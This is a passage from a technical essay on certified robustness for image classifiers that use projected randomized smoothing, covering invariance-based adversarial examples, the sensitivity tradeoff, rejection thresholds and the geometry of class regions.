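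A cutoff at a fraction f of the maximum frequency keeps f² of the frequencies. Keeping 450 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions is roughly equivalent to a cutoff of 38% if the components divide evenly among the three colour channels, or 66% if they all describe brightness. In this range, without amplification, these models would probably classify a joined image the same way as the projected classifier. For SVHN's 150 components, the range is 22% to 38%, which is closer to the cutoff where the models disagreed with one another.

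No one appears to have tested how much amplification it takes before people name the second picture. The nullspace attacks of Pfrommer and colleagues were harder to see than ordinary attacks of the same size. But those attacks were chosen to mislead a network, and a pattern designed to mislead a person could look quite different.

### Excessive invariance

An ordinary adversarial example exploits a classifier that is too sensitive, because its answer changes when the correct label does not. A joined image that people see as a cat exploits the opposite fault, because the classifier's answer stays the same when the correct label changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

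Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, which turns the d numbers of an image into d other numbers and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. Only the first few of these numbers, one score per class, determine the network's answer. They took the scores from one image and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet. On an ordinary, non-invertible ImageNet network, they used gradient descent to produce approximately the same effect.

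On MNIST, a second classifier that saw only the ignored numbers had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the original network's 0.39%. Either the ignored numbers or the remaining ones were enough to identify almost every digit, so the network could reach high accuracy in training without using both.

Jacobsen and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to make the second classifier fail. The second classifier's error rose to 27.70%, while the network's own error stayed at 0.38%. Swapping the ignored numbers now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. This remedy does not carry over directly to projected smoothing, because the designer fixes the projection before training the network. If the nullspace contains class information, only a different subspace can recover it.

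In another experiment, which bears on the third premise, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the class. When they left this pixel out at test time, a standard network that had made no errors in training misclassified 73.80% of the images, although the digits were just as legible. A projected classifier could fail similarly if it relies on coarse patterns, such as the blue sky behind aeroplanes, that later stop predicting the class. Retraining could teach an ordinary network to use fine detail instead, but a projected classifier never receives the detail that the projection removes.

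*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) analyses a case that matches a linear projection exactly. The points lie in 500 dimensions on two spheres around the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The classifier measures the point's distance from the origin but ignores ten coordinates, so p = 490. It is almost perfect on test data because the ignored coordinates hold on average only 2% of a point's squared length.

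Ignoring ten apparently unimportant coordinates makes the classifier too insensitive to some changes and too sensitive to others. A typical point on the inner sphere can reach the outer one by a step of about 0.70 in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. A point can also move along the outer sphere, with more of its length in the ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner sphere.

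A nonlinear map can also cause invariance errors. The 2019 paper describes a classifier that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image, which makes it very robust to small changes in each pixel. However, an image that people read as a 1 and one they read as a 4 can become identical after this step. By the preimage argument, any certificate for the black-and-white image covers both originals.

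### The tradeoff with sensitivity

Certificates of limited size can also cover changes that should change the answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different correct label. A classifier that is constant beyond this distance from x must get some input wrong, while one that is constant only within a smaller distance may still be too sensitive to larger harmless changes. A distance measure that always ranks harmless changes as smaller than meaningful ones would avoid this dilemma, but the paper proves that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

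An experiment on MNIST tested this. For each digit, an algorithm searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to resemble that image within an ℓ∞ limit. One author also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

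Tramèr and colleagues then gave the images to a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at the same limit of 0.4. On the automatic examples, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same on images whose correct label had changed.

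The compression defence of Bafna and colleagues, which keeps only an image's largest frequency coefficients, had a similar problem. On images where changing about 25 pixels had led people to read a different digit, the defended network agreed with them 38% of the time, compared with 80% for an undefended network.

The evidence for the tradeoff comes mainly from MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks were robust to such large changes at the time. In the kept directions, projected smoothing certifies radii far too small to cause this problem. Its radii on CIFAR-10 are around 0.5, while an ImageNet example in the paper needed an ℓ2 change of 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. In the discarded directions, the only limit on the certified change is the valid pixel range. If any valid image with the same p coordinates as x clearly belongs to another class, the certificate guarantees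 that the classifier gives both images the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

### Rejecting inputs far from the data

Many inputs with the same p coordinates as a photograph look like nothing at all. The oracle that Tramèr and colleagues use to define correct labels has an extra "garbage class" for inputs that people could not label. A projected classifier has no such class, so even a photograph buried in nullspace noise keeps its label and its certificate. (Under their definition this is not an invariance-based adversarial example, because the altered input must still have a proper label.)

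Rejecting these inputs would be straightforward, since the projection already provides a measure of how far an input lies from the subspace:

r(x) = ‖x − UUᵀx‖₂.

The system could refuse to answer whenever r(x) exceeds a threshold T, chosen so that the system accepts nearly all clean images. The guarantee would then be that if the system accepts x and ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ is below R, it either gives x + δ the same label or rejects it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar guarantee in certificates based on Lipschitz constants, where the answers at two nearby inputs must agree unless the classifier abstains on one of them.

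The system is guaranteed to answer only if the nullspace part v of the perturbation is limited. By the triangle inequality, r(x + δ) is at most r(x) + ‖v‖₂, so the system accepts x + δ whenever ‖v‖₂ ≤ T − r(x). If T = 3 and r(x) = 2, the system still accepts the input after any nullspace change of length up to 1. The region in which the answer provably stays the same is now a cylinder of finite length. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where the discarded part of the cat has length 2, the rule rejects every joined image with s above 1.5.

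An attacker who keeps r below the threshold cannot change the label by altering the image along the discarded directions. The rule therefore does not depend on detecting adversarial examples, which often fails against attackers who know about the detector. The threshold limits how different an accepted image can look from its projection.

The system also rejects some images that people can read. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every pixel value has a nullspace part of length about 5.1 when p = 450, which is well above the threshold in the example. An attacker could use such noise to stop the system from answering. This may be acceptable if a person can check the rejected images, but less so in a vehicle that has to react immediately. Natural images with a lot of fine texture would also have large values of r, so the system would reject them unless the threshold were high. An image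 with a low r can still be unnatural, because the flat subspace also contains double exposures and coarse blotches.

### Certificates around attacked inputs

A certified region can also be centered on an input that an attacker has already altered. Experiments usually start from a clean image with a known label, so a large radius means a successful attack on that image must be large. A deployed system receives images of unknown origin, and Cullen and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the certificate whether someone has already attacked the image.

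In the earlier example in the plane, the clean input has coordinate 1.0 along U, and the boundary between A and B is at 0.7. If the attacker adds −0.6·U, the coordinate drops to 0.4. By symmetry, B now gets 88.5% of the vote, and the system certifies B with radius 0.3, the same radius A had. No guarantee has failed, because the altered input lies outside the certified region of the clean input. But someone who sees only the altered input gets an equally strong certificate for the wrong class.

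With projected smoothing, this certificate is also unbounded. A change along the nullspace could not have caused the error and cannot correct it.

Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie near a decision boundary, but they regard this as a heuristic without theoretical support. They think the only information a user can reliably act on is that an input has no certificate. This seems too pessimistic when the attacker's changes have a known limit. If the clean image was classified correctly with a certificate that covers every change the attacker could make, the altered image must also get the right label. However, the system cannot check this condition without the clean image.

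They also warn that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. With projected smoothing, an attacker who knows U already knows that perturbing the discarded directions is useless, so the radius adds information only about the kept directions.

### The dimension of class regions

The inputs that a network assigns confidently to one class can be far more varied than natural images of that class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli argue that this explains adversarial examples. For each class, they collected inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network's confidence exceeded 90%. They then measured the effective dimension of the collection by its participation ratio,

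(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if it is equal in all d directions.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class, it was about 10. A second method, which uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, gave a dimension of at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Across 18 networks, those more accurate under attack had lower dimensions, though even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. Some samples from the most robust networks looked like recognisable dogs, horses or deer, but only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

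If a network's confidence varies continuously, any input with more than 90% confidence has a small full-dimensional neighbourhood where confidence also exceeds 90%. Strictly, the class region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over the directions. Because the search starts from noise that is equally strong in every direction, a network that needs only small adjustments to the noise will automatically have a high participation ratio.

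Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a formula for a simplified case. They replace the class region with a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension k, and calculate its expected squared distance from a random point in the cube of possible images as about

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − r)²,

where r is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For CIFAR-10, this is about 500 when k is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension and roughly the same volume as a standard network's class region. In their account, high-dimensional class regions fill so much of the input space that every image is close to all of them.

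A projected classifier is a useful test of this account. Because it ignores the nullspace, each of its class regions extends in at least d − p directions, or 2,622 for CIFAR-10 with p = 450. If the trend across the 18 networks also holds here, the classifier should be very fragile.

But extending the class regions along the nullspace does not bring them any closer together. For an input x in one class region and y in another,

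‖x − y‖₂ ≥ ‖Uᵀx − Uᵀy‖₂,

because projection never lengthens a difference. Two regions are therefore at least as far apart in the input space as they are in the projected space. This is an inference from the geometry of projected smoothing; Salvatore and colleagues did not test a projected classifier, and Pfrommer and colleagues did not measure the dimension of their class regions.

The formula gives a different impression because it measures distances from random noise. Two randomly chosen points have an expected squared distance of 512. The expected squared distance from one of them to the set of all inputs, valid or not, that share the other's p coordinates is only 450/6 = 75. Photographs come hardly any closer when the discarded directions are free to vary, because they differ mainly in the kept components. If 2% of the squared distance between a cat and a truck lies in the discarded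 directions, letting the truck move freely along the nullspace brings it only 1% closer to the cat.

Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from noise and from photographs were correlated in the networks they tested, but this need not hold for a projected classifier. High dimension along the nullspace reflects how many unnatural inputs the classifier labels and is a poor measure of its sensitivity. It would make more sense to assess sensitivity by measuring the class regions in the projected space, where their dimension can be at most 450.
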